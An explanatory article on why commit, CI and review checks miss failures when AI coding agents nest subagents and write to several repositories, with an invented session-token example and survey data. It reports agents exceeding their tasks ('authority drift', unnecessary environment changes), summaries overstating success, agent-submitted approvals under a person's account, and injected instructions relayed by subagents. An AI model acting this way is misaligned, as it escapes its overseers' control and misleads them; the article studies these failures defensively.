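# Why verification boundaries break when AI agents spawn nested subtasks or write to several repositories

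## What a check on a commit or a pipeline establishes

In software development, verification means showing that a change to a program does what it should and breaks nothing else. Teams do most of it at a few fixed points, such as when a programmer saves a change, when colleagues decide whether to accept it, and when an automated pipeline builds and tests the result. Each check has a verification boundary, which is the limit of what it examines, including which files, in which version, and at which moment. This works well when one person makes one change in one place. AI agents now split jobs into subtasks and write to several repositories (separately versioned stores of code) during one task, so a given check may not examine the decision that makes the result unsafe. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) cites GitHub's figure of more than 17 million pull requests (proposed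 code changes) a month from agents in June 2026.

Most of the vocabulary comes from Git, which tracks versions of code, and GitHub, which hosts Git repositories. A commit is a saved snapshot of the whole repository, with an author, a committer and a message, rather than a list of changes (GitHub, *Commits are snapshots, not diffs*, 2020). A diff is the line-by-line difference between two versions, and is what a reviewer usually reads. A pull request, as GitHub's *About pull requests* defines it, proposes merging code changes from one branch (a parallel line of commits) into another and gives colleagues a place to discuss them first. Continuous integration (CI) is a service that builds the code and runs its automated tests whenever someone pushes new commits. The merge gate is the set of tests and approvals a change must pass before it enters the main branch.

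An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools that let it read files, write them and run programs. In a tool call, the model requests an action, such as running a shell command, and the surrounding program carries it out and returns the output. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent in Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent, works in its own context window (the text the model has in front of it) and returns only a summary, so the parent agent does not receive anything the summary omits.

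### What the record of a merge contains

GitHub's *About protected branches* describes a widely used merge gate. A team can require a set number of approving reviews and name the status checks, usually CI jobs, that must pass.

A green test result applies to one commit. It shows that the tests in that job ran on that version of the repository, with the versions of outside libraries the job installed, and that none of them failed. It does not establish that the change is correct. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) interprets a green result similarly narrowly, as showing that a particular check, configured in a particular way, did not fail on a particular version.

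GitHub counts a required check as passed even if it finished as "skipped" or "neutral". Unless the team names a specific app as the expected source, any person or program with write access can set a check's status. By default, the rules requiring these checks do not apply to administrators.

A required check covers only what its job runs. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a gate of this kind at Bashi AI, a London fintech startup where agents contributed to at least 657 of the 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. The required check was a job called "test". In October the team added a second job for row-level security, the database rules that limit which records a given user can see, but that job ran only after the merge. Passing the gate therefore established nothing about row-level security, and a reader of the pull request would have had to open the CI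 configuration to learn this.

Test results also vary for reasons unrelated to the code. A Bashi AI engineer found a test that failed in three of five local runs while CI passed. In a study by Ge and Zhang of 1,960 open-source Java projects, reported by Jarmak, developers reran 3.2% of builds on the same commit, and 67.73% of those reruns ended differently. People rerun builds they already distrust, so this rate can't be used to estimate how often CI is wrong in general, but it does mean that a single result may reflect the machine it ran on.

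When a reviewer approves a change, GitHub stores the state of the diff at that moment and treats it as what the reviewer approved. As Manji points out, the platform otherwise records only an account, a revision, a state and a time. It doesn't record how much the reviewer read or what they thought the change was for.

When agents are involved, a valid approval may not show that a person made the decision. From 3 to 16 October, all 263 merges into Bashi AI's main branch, excluding those by a dependency bot, had a valid approval from an account other than the author's and a passing check on the exact revision merged. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one that an agent session had submitted through the account of Manji, the technical lead. Manji does not claim that all 71 lacked a human decision. He had made the decision himself for some and left others to the session, but he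 kept no record of which were which.

Conditions attached to approvals get lost in the same way. One engineer approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition". GitHub stored both as ordinary approvals, and both were merged with the precondition unmet. All this evidence comes from one small firm examining its own process, so it shows what a clean record can hide but not how often that happens elsewhere.

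A merge with both marks is therefore evidence, roughly, that specific tests passed on a specific version with specific dependencies, and that a particular person, or at least that person's account, approved that specific diff.

### The four assumptions

Nobody deploys software merely because some tests passed on some commit. People deploy it because they infer that the change is safe to run, and that inference needs four assumptions which neither the tests nor the approval can supply:

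1. The diff contains the whole change.
2. The tested state is the state that will run.
3. The author knew the purpose of the change and the conditions attached to it.
4. One log covers the work.

A diff shows changes to the files in one repository. It doesn't show that an agent altered a database from the command line or read a file of passwords into its context. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) bases its survey of developers on this gap between the code an agent produces and the actions it takes while producing it. If a change is safe only together with an edit in another repository, the diff is also incomplete, even if every line of it is correct.

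The tested state can differ from the running one because other people keep changing the code in the meantime. GitHub's "strict" setting requires a branch to be up to date with its target before merging. Its "loose" setting does not, and GitHub warns that checks may then fail after the merge if the changes are incompatible. A loose gate can therefore accept stale evidence, which is evidence about code that has changed, or whose dependencies have changed, since the check ran. Both settings apply to a single repository, so neither covers the combined state, the particular versions of all the repositories that run together.

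The assumption about purpose is easy to overlook because it often holds without any extra effort when the author is human. A programmer who has talked to the person making the request remembers its conditions and can object when a colleague's edit violates one. An agent has only its instructions and whatever it reads while working. If the instructions omit a condition, the agent can recover it only by luck, from a comment or test that happens to mention it. Treude and Baltes list five things a pull request provides: integration, review, accountability, a way in for outside contributors, and the rationale for a change. A pull request can include that rationale only if its author knew it.

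The history of a change made by hand is mostly in the commits and the pull request discussion. To reconstruct twelve weeks of agent work, Manji needed GitHub's records, about 2,240 session files, the coordination files with briefs and handoffs, and the live settings of the merge gate. No transcripts survived from sessions before 14 September because Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days. None of the sources recorded who had decided to accept a change approved through the lead's account. In Treude and Baltes' review of 50 industry documents, 22 described the loss of the prompts, actions and decisions behind agent-written code as a problem. None of the 22 reported testing whether keeping such records helps reviewers find defects.

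### How developers review agents' work now

A careful reviewer could make up for a failed assumption by looking beyond the diff or asking a colleague who knows the neighbouring code. The available data suggest that colleagues are rarely involved.

*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) covers 25,264 pull requests made by GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Claude Code from May to July 2025, in 2,361 repositories with at least 100 stars. In 78.9% of the pull requests, a single developer both reviewed the agent's contribution and committed code to it. (The paper's count for this group, 19,488, is 77.1% of the total, but the difference is small.) In another 9.8%, one person reviewed the contribution and no human committed code. One developer therefore handled nearly nine in ten pull requests, and this was the dominant pattern in both large and small projects.

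Having only one reviewer doesn't necessarily make a review bad. Raida told Help Net Security, for its article *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, that projects merged 81.2% of the single-reviewer pull requests and 80.3% of those with several people involved. These figures only compare acceptance rates. The dataset doesn't include reverts or later bug fixes, so it can't show whether a second reviewer would have caught anything.

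Solo review is common for human pull requests but more common for agent ones. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the author was the only human reviewer in 40.1% of agent pull requests and 21.5% of human ones. A single person other than the author did the review in 4.6% of agent pull requests and 18.7% of human ones. Of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), only 1,501 had any review comments. These counts may understate how much review happens because, as Treude and Baltes note, a review inside an agent conversation leaves no comment on the pull request. Data from mid-2025 also describe early adopters, and agents have changed a lot since then.

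In a newer survey, Wu and colleagues collected answers from 203 developers in August and September 2026. To review agent-written code, 56% inspected diffs, 38% relied on automated tests or CI, and 21% relied on another developer. Only 20% (41 people) logged or audited what the agent did. Among the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a privileged command or calling an outside service, without looking closely. The share was 67% among the less careful reviewers, but the difference was not statistically significant, so developers who review code carefully are apparently no more careful about the actions they approve.

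The respondents were volunteers recruited through social media, referrals and the survey platform Prolific, and they reported on their own habits, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole profession. Still, sampling alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 56% and 20%. Reviewers focus on the diff, so they can miss any part of the change that it doesn't contain.

### An invented example: session handling in three repositories

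In this invented example, a company's web application keeps customers signed in with a token, a signed string that the browser sends with every request. The code is in three repositories. The first contains a library that issues and checks tokens. The second contains a service that uses the library to answer customers' requests. The third is a deployment repository that lists the programs running in production, including a revocation service that tracks cancelled sessions. The library queries the revocation service whenever it checks a token.

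A user asks a planner (an agent that divides work among subagents) to make sign-in sessions last longer, but requires that a revoked session stop working immediately.

1. The planner writes three briefs, for agents A, B and C, and omits the condition.
2. Agent A, in the library repository, extends the life of a token from 15 minutes to 24 hours. It also removes the revocation check along with the test for it, and notes in the changelog that callers must now check for revocation themselves.
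3. A reports back only "lifetime extended, tests pass".
4. Agent B upgrades the library in the service repository and adds no check.
5. Agent C finds nothing that still calls the revocation service and removes it from the deployment repository as unused.
6. The company deploys all three changes.

Each repository's checks pass, and a developer approves each diff. The library's remaining tests confirm that a token lasts 24 hours and then expires. The service's tests send requests with valid tokens, but none revokes a session, because the library used to handle revocation. The deployment checks confirm that the configuration is well formed and that no listed program depends on a missing one. Then a customer loses a laptop, an administrator revokes the session, and whoever has the laptop stays signed in for up to 24 hours.

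The assumption that the author knew the purpose and its conditions fails in step 1, when the planner leaves out part of the request. Three agents then write code after seeing only half of the request.

When A removes the revocation check from the library in step 2, the library's diff no longer shows the whole change, which is complete only once every caller has its own check. A states this in its changelog note. The four-word report in step 3 breaks the assumption of a single log, because the new requirement for callers is recorded in the library repository and A's transcript but not in the records that the planner and B work from.

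B's upgrade in step 4 again breaks the assumption that the diff contains the whole change. The service's diff shows a new version number, but the behaviour that changed is in another repository. B also lacks the condition, so it has no particular reason to search the changelog for anything about revocation. Step 5 goes wrong because C lacks the condition too. C is right that nothing calls the revocation service any more, but with the condition in its brief, it could have reported the missing caller as a fault instead of cleaning up after it.

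The deployment in step 6 breaks the assumption that the tested state is the one that will run. Each pipeline tested its own repository's change, and no test run covered the three new versions together. Even a combined run would have exposed the fault only if it included a test that revokes a session and then tries to use it.

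## How nested subtasks lose conditions and pass on authority

In the session-handling example, the problem began when the planner left the condition about revoked sessions out of its three briefs. No repository has a record of that choice, because the planner made it before any code changed. Delegation also passes on authority, since a subagent usually starts with most of its parent's permissions, whether or not its subtask needs them.

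### One delegation, from request to commit

Conditions can first get lost in Agent A's part of the job, when the planner decides who handles each piece of the request. "Make tokens last 24 hours" clearly belongs to the library, but "A revoked session must stop working immediately" has no obvious owner because it depends on the library, the service and the deployment together. Conditions like this are probably the easiest to drop, since each brief looks complete without them.

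Next, the planner hands instructions down to A. According to Anthropic, an ordinary subagent in Claude Code sees neither the conversation so far nor the files its parent has read. It works from the parent's summary of the task. *Subagents*, the documentation for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, describes a similar clean start and says the subagent receives a prompt with "all necessary context". But the parent agent decides what is necessary, so the prompt will lack any condition the parent has overlooked.

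Claude Code has two partial remedies. It loads a project's standing instructions, stored in CLAUDE.md files, into most subagents, so a rule about revocation written there would reach A even if the planner left it out. The built-in Explore and Plan subagents skip these files, and Anthropic advises users to restate any rule those subagents need. A parent can also start a fork, a subagent that inherits the whole conversation, so a forked version of A would at least have received the user's condition.

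If A finds its brief unclear while working, it can't ask the user, because Claude Code removes the tool for asking the user questions from every subagent except forks. A can look for clues in the code. In the example, the old revocation test was a good clue, but A's brief didn't explain why the test mattered, so A deleted it along with the check.

When A reports back, its four-word report leaves out the caveat about callers. With deeper nesting, several summaries in a row have to repeat the caveat for it to reach the user, because in an interactive Claude Code session only the top-level subagent's summary returns to the user. Claude Code marks a result as partial when a subagent hits its turn limit, but that doesn't apply here because A finished its work and only its report was incomplete.

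Summaries can also turn a weak signal into a claim of success. In *Loop Engineering*, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how they run coding agents at MewDesign, a commercial design product. In one example, a deployment server answers a request with HTTP 200. This response proves that the server accepted the request, but it doesn't justify an agent's report of "deployed", because the new version may not be running yet.

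Finally, the parent commits the result. A commit normally identifies its author and committer only by a name and email address from the machine or account settings. Cursor subagents share their parent's working copy by default, so edits by several of them can end up in one commit under one name. That commit doesn't show that A chose to remove the check, that the planner had left out the condition, or that the user had set one.

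### How deeply current tools nest

Claude Code's limit on subagent nesting has changed several times in 2026. In June, subagents could start their own subagents "up to 5 levels deep" (Anthropic, *v2.1.172* release note, 10 June), a cap that Anthropic (2026) explained as protection against runaway trees of agents. Six weeks later, Anthropic turned nesting off by default and limited a session to 20 subagents at a time, according to Ishikawa (2026) in *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates*. By late November, the documentation gave a default of three layers.

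The table compares the defaults in the documentation of Anthropic, Cursor and OpenAI's *Subagents*, which covers the coding agent Codex.

| Tool | Layers of subagents by default | Authority a subagent starts with |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (November 2026) | 3, adjustable | The main conversation's tools, minus a few, and its permission mode |
| Cursor (November 2026) | 2 | All the parent's tools, including connections to outside services |
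| Codex (June 2026) | 1, adjustable | The parent's sandbox (the limits on what it can touch) and approval settings |

OpenAI recommends keeping the depth limit at one unless a job needs recursion, because a broad instruction to delegate can otherwise make agents multiply at every layer. Its June documentation described Codex as starting subagents only when a user asks for them. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*, a release later that month added a "proactive" setting in which Codex may start them on its own, though the depth limit still applies. So a user may not know how many handoffs a request went through.

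### A simple model of loss

Suppose each handoff keeps a given condition with probability *p*, and that each handoff succeeds or fails independently of the others. The condition then survives *n* handoffs with probability *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 0.95, the condition survives three handoffs with probability 0.86 and five with probability 0.77. For a 95% chance of surviving five, *p* would have to be about 0.99. (The 0.95 is purely an illustration, not a measurement.)

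A condition is as likely to be lost across parallel briefs as down a chain with the same number of handoffs. If each handoff keeps a condition with probability 0.95, three separate briefs from a planner all contain it with probability 0.95³, or 0.86. A request with four conditions, passed down three layers, keeps all of them with probability 0.95¹², or 0.54. Caveats can be lost in the same way, but they pass through more handoffs. A's warning to callers must go up to the planner and then down to B, which takes two handoffs even in a tree with one layer.

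Real handoffs are unlikely to be independent, and the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose half of all conditions are prominent enough that every handoff keeps them, and each handoff keeps the other half with probability 0.9. The average is still 0.95, but the average chance of surviving five handoffs rises to about 0.80. In general, the formula with an average *p* is too pessimistic when conditions differ in this way. An agent may also rediscover a lost condition in a comment or a test, which the model doesn't allow for.

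Repeated summarising has the opposite effect, lowering *p* at later handoffs. "A revoked session must stop working immediately" may become "keep revocation working" in one brief and "handle revocation" in the next, and the vaguer phrase is easier to drop. If *p* falls from 0.95 at the first handoff to 0.93, 0.91, 0.89 and 0.87 at the later ones, the condition's chance of surviving all five is 0.62, compared with 0.77 if *p* stays at 0.95.

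The three briefs in the example could also all fail together, because one planner read the request once and wrote all of them. If the planner had a 0.05 probability of missing the condition and otherwise copied it into every brief, all three agents would receive it with probability 0.95, which is better than the 0.86 for independent briefs. But if the planner missed the condition, no agent would have it, so none could correct the others.

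The same thing can happen with a fact. Suppose a planner gives several agents the wrong base revision, the commit they should each start from. Every handoff transmits the revision perfectly, so *p* is 1, and every agent builds on the wrong code. Comparing their results would not reveal the error, because they all share it. Somebody has to check the revision against the repository.

Nesting depth doesn't matter if each agent gets the condition from the source rather than from the agent above it. When Claude Code runs non-interactively, a user can attach the same text to the instructions of every subagent except forks, at every layer. Pang and colleagues go further and ban private summaries between agents. Their planning agent publishes a plan, a person approves that exact version, and the building agent then reloads the issue, the approved plan and the current base revision itself. This would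 catch the wrong revision, but it wouldn't restore a condition missing from the plan, so a lot depends on whether the person approving it notices the gap.

Pang and colleagues' evidence is an audit of 50 records from 26 work items. Five pull requests reached the point of approval for a test release; three went ahead and two stopped before merging. They show that a small company can work this way, but they had no comparison group and do not claim that their method causes fewer failures.

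### What studies of multi-agent failures have measured

The best-known evidence on failures between agents is a taxonomy by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They collected execution traces, the logs of what each agent wrote and did, from seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. Six expert annotators read traces and refined a list of failure types until they applied it consistently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

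The result was 14 failure modes in three categories. In the spring 2025 version of the paper, 41.8% of the failures concerned task specification or system design. Another 36.9% were misalignment between agents, such as one agent ignoring what another had told it. The remaining 21.3% were verification failures.

Several of the failure modes match steps in A's story. Failing to ask for clarification made up 11.7% of all failures, and disobeying the task specification made up 11.0%. Ending the task too early, verifying it incompletely and verifying it incorrectly each made up between 6.7% and 7.8%. Withholding information from another agent, the mode closest to A's missing caveat, accounted for 1.7%, and loss of conversation history for 3.3%.

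These last two figures are shares of the failures that annotators recognised, so they don't give the chance of a failure at each handoff, and *p* can't be estimated from them. They may also undercount handoff loss, because an omission is harder to see in a trace than a repeated step or an early stop. An annotator who reads the planner's brief to A will find nothing wrong with it unless they compare it with the user's original message. A lost condition may also show up further down under another label, such as incomplete verification. The models and frameworks date from 2025 or earlier, and today's may fail in different proportions.

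*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests coding more directly, with more than 600 tasks across 12 software libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same code. Each feature can be built alone, but the two may conflict unless the agents coordinate. Pairs of agents had success rates 30% lower on average than a single agent building both features. Khatua and colleagues attribute this to vague or badly timed messages, broken commitments and wrong expectations about what the partner was doing. The agents were equal partners, not a parent and its subagents, so the 30% doesn't measure delegation. It is still evidence that being able to communicate doesn't ensure that capable agents will tell their colleagues what they need to know.

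Jarmak reports on 1,750 runs in which four models attempted 50 tasks. One model submitted a solution every time, but only 44% of its solutions passed an external test. A parent agent that treated each of this model's submissions as a completed task would have been wrong more than half the time.

### Why a second agent may repeat the first one's mistake

Another agent can review the work. Cursor offers a template for a "verifier" subagent that is told to be sceptical, run the tests and look for edge cases, which should catch the kind of unfinished work in Jarmak's figures. But the verifier's first instruction is to identify what the builder claimed to have completed. If A claims to have extended a token's lifetime, the verifier checks the lifetime and confirms the claim, but it may not check whether the original task allowed the change.

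Pang and colleagues call this correlated review, in which a reviewer with the builder's premise and context may just restate the builder's conclusion. As an invented example, suppose 10% of changes are faulty and a reviewer catches 80% of the faults, so faulty changes that reach the main branch make up 2% of all changes. Now suppose half of the faults come from an omission in a brief that the reviewer shares. The reviewer misses all of those (5% of changes) and a fifth of the rest (1%), so the figure rises to 6%, three times as many as before, even though the reviewer is just as skilled.

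Software engineers met a version of this problem long before language models. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs would fail independently, which would make a majority vote among them very reliable. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each on a million test cases. The programs were individually good, but several failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and students who hadn't copied from each other made mistakes in the same places.

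Language models have more in common than those students did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more similar among models from the same company, and also among larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and code review may be different. Still, choosing another company's model as the reviewer probably helps less than one might hope.

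The independence of a review seems to depend more on the reviewer's information than on its job title or model. The reviewer needs the user's original request so that it can notice what the brief leaves out. It should derive its own tests from that request instead of running only the builder's tests. It should also get its evidence from somewhere other than the builder's report. Pang and colleagues require this separate evidence, which can come, for instance, from querying the running system for its version after a deployment. They add that the evidence can be independent without a separate person or model.

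If the reviewer of A's change had seen the user's message, it would have checked how a revoked session stops working, and could have tested this. Even then, it might have read in the changelog that callers must now do the check, and approved the change on the reasonable assumption that B would add it. It could confirm this only by looking in another repository.

### Inherited authority

Besides lacking information, subagents tend to have more access than they need. In the example, the planner needs access to all three repositories, but A needs only the library. If A starts with the planner's credentials (the secret keys or tokens that prove who is asking), A can also write to the service and deployment repositories.

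Pang and colleagues list "authority drift" among the failures they kept seeing. It occurs when an agent treats a broad objective as permission to extend its task, change another agent's branch or touch the production system. Telling the agent not to is a weak defence. Jarmak, discussing a database incident, says the possible damage depends on what an agent is able to do, and a warning in its prompt doesn't reduce that. At MewDesign, each agent has an explicit list of prohibited actions, so the planning agent, for example, may not write code or approve its own plan. But the company enforces only some of these limits through tools and credentials, and relies on the agents' instructions for the rest.

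The coding tools let users narrow a subagent's access, with some exceptions. A Claude Code subagent without editing tools can still change files if it has command-line access. If the main conversation runs in a permissive mode, such as the one that accepts all edits, its subagents run in that mode too, and Anthropic notes that Claude Code ignores any stricter mode set in their definitions. Codex likewise applies the parent's current approval choices to each new subagent, even if the subagent's own file sets different defaults.

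Authority can also spread upwards. When a background subagent in Claude Code asks for permission and the user gives an answer that lasts for the session, Claude Code applies it to the whole session, including the main conversation. A user who thinks they are allowing only one subagent to run one kind of command has also allowed the main conversation and every other subagent to run it.

*Building an internal agent*, which describes a system its author built at work, questions whether giving subagents less access is meaningfully more secure, though it may add some friction. One reason for doubt is that the parent keeps its full rights and acts on what the subagent reports. A read-only subagent that picks up a malicious instruction from a web page can't carry it out, but it can pass it on in its summary. Claude Code labels these reports as having no authority of their own and scans them for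 text that imitates its own messages. The parent may still follow the instruction, and then only the usual permission checks on the parent remain.

### Tokens that can only get narrower

A stricter approach puts the limit in the credential itself. In *Macaroons* (2014), Birgisson, Politz and colleagues at Google and elsewhere described a token that any holder can restrict but nobody can widen again. It works like this:

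1. The server keeps a secret key *K*. It issues a token with an identifier and a signature, *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier). HMAC is a function that mixes a key with a text so that nobody can work backwards from the result to the key.
2. To add a restriction *c*₁, such as "library repository only", the holder computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁). It passes on the identifier, the restriction and *s*₁, and keeps *s*₀ to itself.
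3. The next holder can add *c*₂ in the same way, using *s*₁ as the key. It can't remove *c*₁, because it would need *s*₀ for that.
4. When somebody presents the token, the server starts from *K*, recomputes the whole chain and checks that every restriction holds.

Each restriction on a token adds a condition that must be true, so it can never grant anything new. The holder can add one without contacting the server, which suits an agent that starts many short-lived subagents. A narrower token achieves little if the subagent can get the parent's original token, which may be exposed because subagents often run on the same machine as the parent, with the same files and environment variables.

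GitHub's access tokens for applications are less flexible. A registered application can request a token that is limited to particular repositories and permissions and expires after an hour. The program running a planner could request one for each subagent, but the subagent couldn't narrow it further without going back to GitHub.

### Identities that name both the person and the agent

A narrow token limits what A can do, but it doesn't necessarily show whom A is acting for. If the agent uses the person's account, its actions look like theirs, as with the approvals that an agent session submitted through Manji's account. If it uses its own account, the record doesn't identify the person.

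GitLab, another host for Git repositories, has a feature called composite identity that ties the agent's service account to the person who made the request. A request succeeds only if both of them have access, so neither can use the other's permissions to reach a project that is closed to them.

Designs for longer chains usually start from OAuth, a family of standards for giving one program limited access to another on a user's behalf. RFC 8693, the 2020 OAuth standard for token exchange, distinguishes impersonation, where the agent becomes indistinguishable from the user, from delegation, where the agent keeps its own identity. A delegated token names the user as the subject and the current agent as the actor. The actor field can also contain the previous actor, which can contain the one before it. A token for A could therefore name the user as subject and A as actor, with the planner nested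 inside the actor field.

However, RFC 8693 limits how a server may use this chain. When deciding access, the server must consider only the subject, the token's other top-level contents and the current actor. Earlier actors are included only for information, so the server can record that A was acting for the planner, but it can't refuse A because the planner shouldn't have delegated the job. The standard also doesn't require each token to be narrower than the last, as it would be with macaroons. That depends on the issuing server's policy.

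Newer proposals are meant to fit agents into this framework. In a 2025 draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (the body that publishes the OAuth standards), Senarath and Dissanayaka propose that the user consent to a specific agent by name and that the resulting token identify both the user and the agent. A separate draft on "transaction tokens" describes short-lived signed tokens that identify a request's original user and purpose as it passes through a company's internal services. Anyone can submit a draft, and many never become standards. Some tools keep a simpler record. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, writes a subagent's role and scope of control into its session data when the subagent starts. But if an administrator later changes the permitted nesting depth, existing sessions gain or lose the tools for starting subagents, so the original record may not match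 what the subagent could do later.

### A chain for the session-handling example

The company could combine these ideas by using narrowing tokens that also name the user and the chain of agents. GitHub doesn't accept such tokens, so a proxy between the agents and GitHub would have to check them.

| Holder | Restriction added | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, for the user | Three repositories, no merging, expires in eight hours | Push branches and open pull requests in all three |
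| Agent A, for the planner | Library only, expires in one hour | Push a branch and open a pull request in the library |
| Agent B, for the planner | Service only, expires in one hour | The same in the service repository |
| Agent C, for the planner | Deployment repository only, expires in one hour | The same in the deployment repository |
| A subagent that A starts to look for old tests | Reading only | Read the library |

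This is an improvement. A can't edit the service, even to be helpful, C can't touch the library, and none of them can merge its own work. If A's token leaks, it stops working after an hour. Unlike the commit alone, the proxy's log would also show that A pushed the library change for the planner, which was working for the user.

The customer's stolen laptop would still stay signed in, because every harmful step was within the permissions that a careful administrator would have granted. A's job was to edit the library, and its edit removed the revocation check. B was allowed to upgrade a dependency, and C to remove a program from the deployment list.

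A restriction such as "don't weaken revocation" would have been hard to enforce, because a proxy can check which repository or file a change touches but can't easily detect whether an edit weakens revocation. The planner could have stopped A by blocking changes to the file with the revocation check. But it could only have written that restriction if it had retained the user's condition, and in that case it could have put the condition in the brief.

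## Tool calls and messages that no commit records

In the session-handling example, the proxy's log would show agent A pushing a branch and opening a pull request. But before that, A installs packages, runs tests, reads configuration files and perhaps updates a ticket. Any of these actions can have side effects, meaning changes to something outside the files in A's commit.

### What an agent changes before the merge

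The table adds some invented but ordinary side effects to the example.

| What the agent does | Where a record might exist | What remains after someone reverts the commit |
|---|---|---|
| A installs a newer package so that its tests will run | The machine's package directory | The package, which later tests on that machine will use |
| A's build saves compiled files in a cache shared with other repositories | The cache | The files, until the cache expires |
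| One of A's tests prints a password | A's transcript | The password, which somebody now has to replace |
| A pushes to a branch that colleagues also use | The Git host's activity log | Copies on the machine of anyone who has pulled the branch |
| A closes the ticket | The ticket's history | A closed ticket, and the emails announcing it |
| C stops the revocation service in a shared test environment to see whether anything breaks | The environment's operations log | A stopped service |

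CI often catches the first problem because it installs packages from scratch. It is unlikely to catch the others, which happened elsewhere before it ran.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents change their environment more than a task requires. Agents had to run or test one function in a real repository. A language model then read the logs and flagged unnecessary changes, such as installing packages or switching the repository to another version. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 made such changes in 28% of runs. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, made them in 53% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The lowest rate was 0.5%, but that agent also failed 98% of its tasks, so it may not have done enough to disturb anything. Smolagents with GPT-5 had a low rate, 2.5%, while failing only 11.5% of its tasks.

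These are 2025 models, and newer ones may behave better. The judging model agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of a sample of 200, which is enough to trust the large differences. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash made unnecessary changes in 53% of runs when the software around the model was OpenHands but 11% when it was smolagents, although it failed about half of the tasks with either.

Reading a command before it runs doesn't reliably reveal its side effects. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a standard command that cleans and rebuilds a project. It deletes old build files in one workspace, but in another it deletes the source code and the repository's history because that project's build file defines "clean" differently. They also recorded a script whose name suggested that it checked dependencies. It read a credentials file, printed some output and tried to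 contact three network addresses. It changed no files, so its diff would have been empty.

A team can undo local changes by running the agent in a container (an isolated environment with its own files) and restoring an earlier snapshot. Restoring a snapshot can't undo anything the agent has already sent outside the container. *ShellVis* (2026), a design for previewing shell scripts, simulates changes to files but not requests to arbitrary servers, because nobody can predict how they will respond. Even a request that only reads data can cost money or use up a rate limit.

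A check at merge therefore comes too late for many of these effects. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, show this by following a repository change from the original permission to recovery and possible complaints. They constructed this example from mechanisms described in public papers and documentation, not from an actual incident, and they do not claim that any deployed system followed every step.

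An issue or prompt authorises the agent to work on a repository, often without saying whether it may touch dependencies, infrastructure or security settings. The agent then edits files and runs commands and tests, which leave a fairly good trace. Review usually happens at the pull request, which makes sense if merging is the step with consequences, but not if the tests have already called outside services, a command has exposed a secret, or the agent has changed a shared branch. Reverting the merge restores the files, but other automation may have run by then, and people may have copied a public release.

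Shi and DiFranzo also audited 63 public papers, documents and policies about agents. These sources covered monitoring agents much more often than stopping them in time. Thirty-seven clearly described monitoring or traces, 6 a checkpoint before a consequential action, and 2 a way to recover. One person classified the sources, and companies may have unpublished controls.

### Permitted steps that add up to a violation

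A stricter team could check each tool call before it runs. This would stop some of the side effects in the table, but not violations that arise only from several calls combined.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, describe three ways evidence of danger can be spread over a long run. It can be sparse, with a few revealing steps among hundreds of harmless ones. It can be delayed, so that an early step has its effect much later. Or it can be compositional, with steps that are each safe alone but harmful in sequence. According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, a researcher at Novee Security found a compositional case in coding agents from three vendors, where approvals that each looked reasonable together led to a leak.

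Information-flow control deals with such sequences by attaching labels to data and carrying them along as the data moves. A secrecy label is a set of tags that name the private sources the data came from. Public data has the empty set, ∅. Two rules are enough for a small example:

1. After an agent reads an item, its label becomes the union of its old label and the item's label.
2. An agent may write to a place only if the place's label contains every tag in the agent's label.

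The second rule is the secrecy half of the write rule in *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next. GitHub Next requires an agent to hold a tag before it reads the data. Here, the label grows during the run instead, which makes the chain easier to follow.

Suppose the library repository is public and the service repository is private. The planner is allowed to read and open pull requests in both. While investigating a failed login, it asks a subagent to summarise a log from the service repository, then quotes the summary in a pull request to the library.

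| Step | Check on the single call | What happens to the labels |
|---|---|---|
| The subagent reads the private log | Passes, since it may read the service repository | The subagent's label becomes {service} |
| The subagent returns its summary | None, since this is only a message | The summary has {service}, so the planner's label becomes {service} |
| The planner opens a pull request in the public library | Passes, since it may open pull requests there | Blocked, since ∅ doesn't contain "service" |

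The private information reached a public page in three steps, and the planner and subagent had permission for all of them. A filter that searches the pull request for passwords might not help, because the summary may describe in ordinary words which customer had trouble signing in and when. The check on the third call would need a record of where those words came from, which only the label provides.

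Data can also leak through a decision. If the planner opens the pull request only when a certain customer's name is in the log, the pull request's existence reveals that the name is there, whatever its text contains. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, therefore applies the restrictions on confidential data to any action that depends on that data.

Integrity labels record how much to trust data, and a result is only as trustworthy as its least trusted input. If a stranger comments that the revocation check is redundant and a subagent repeats this in a summary, the summary keeps the comment's low-integrity label. Without the label, the planner might mistake the claim for the subagent's own finding.

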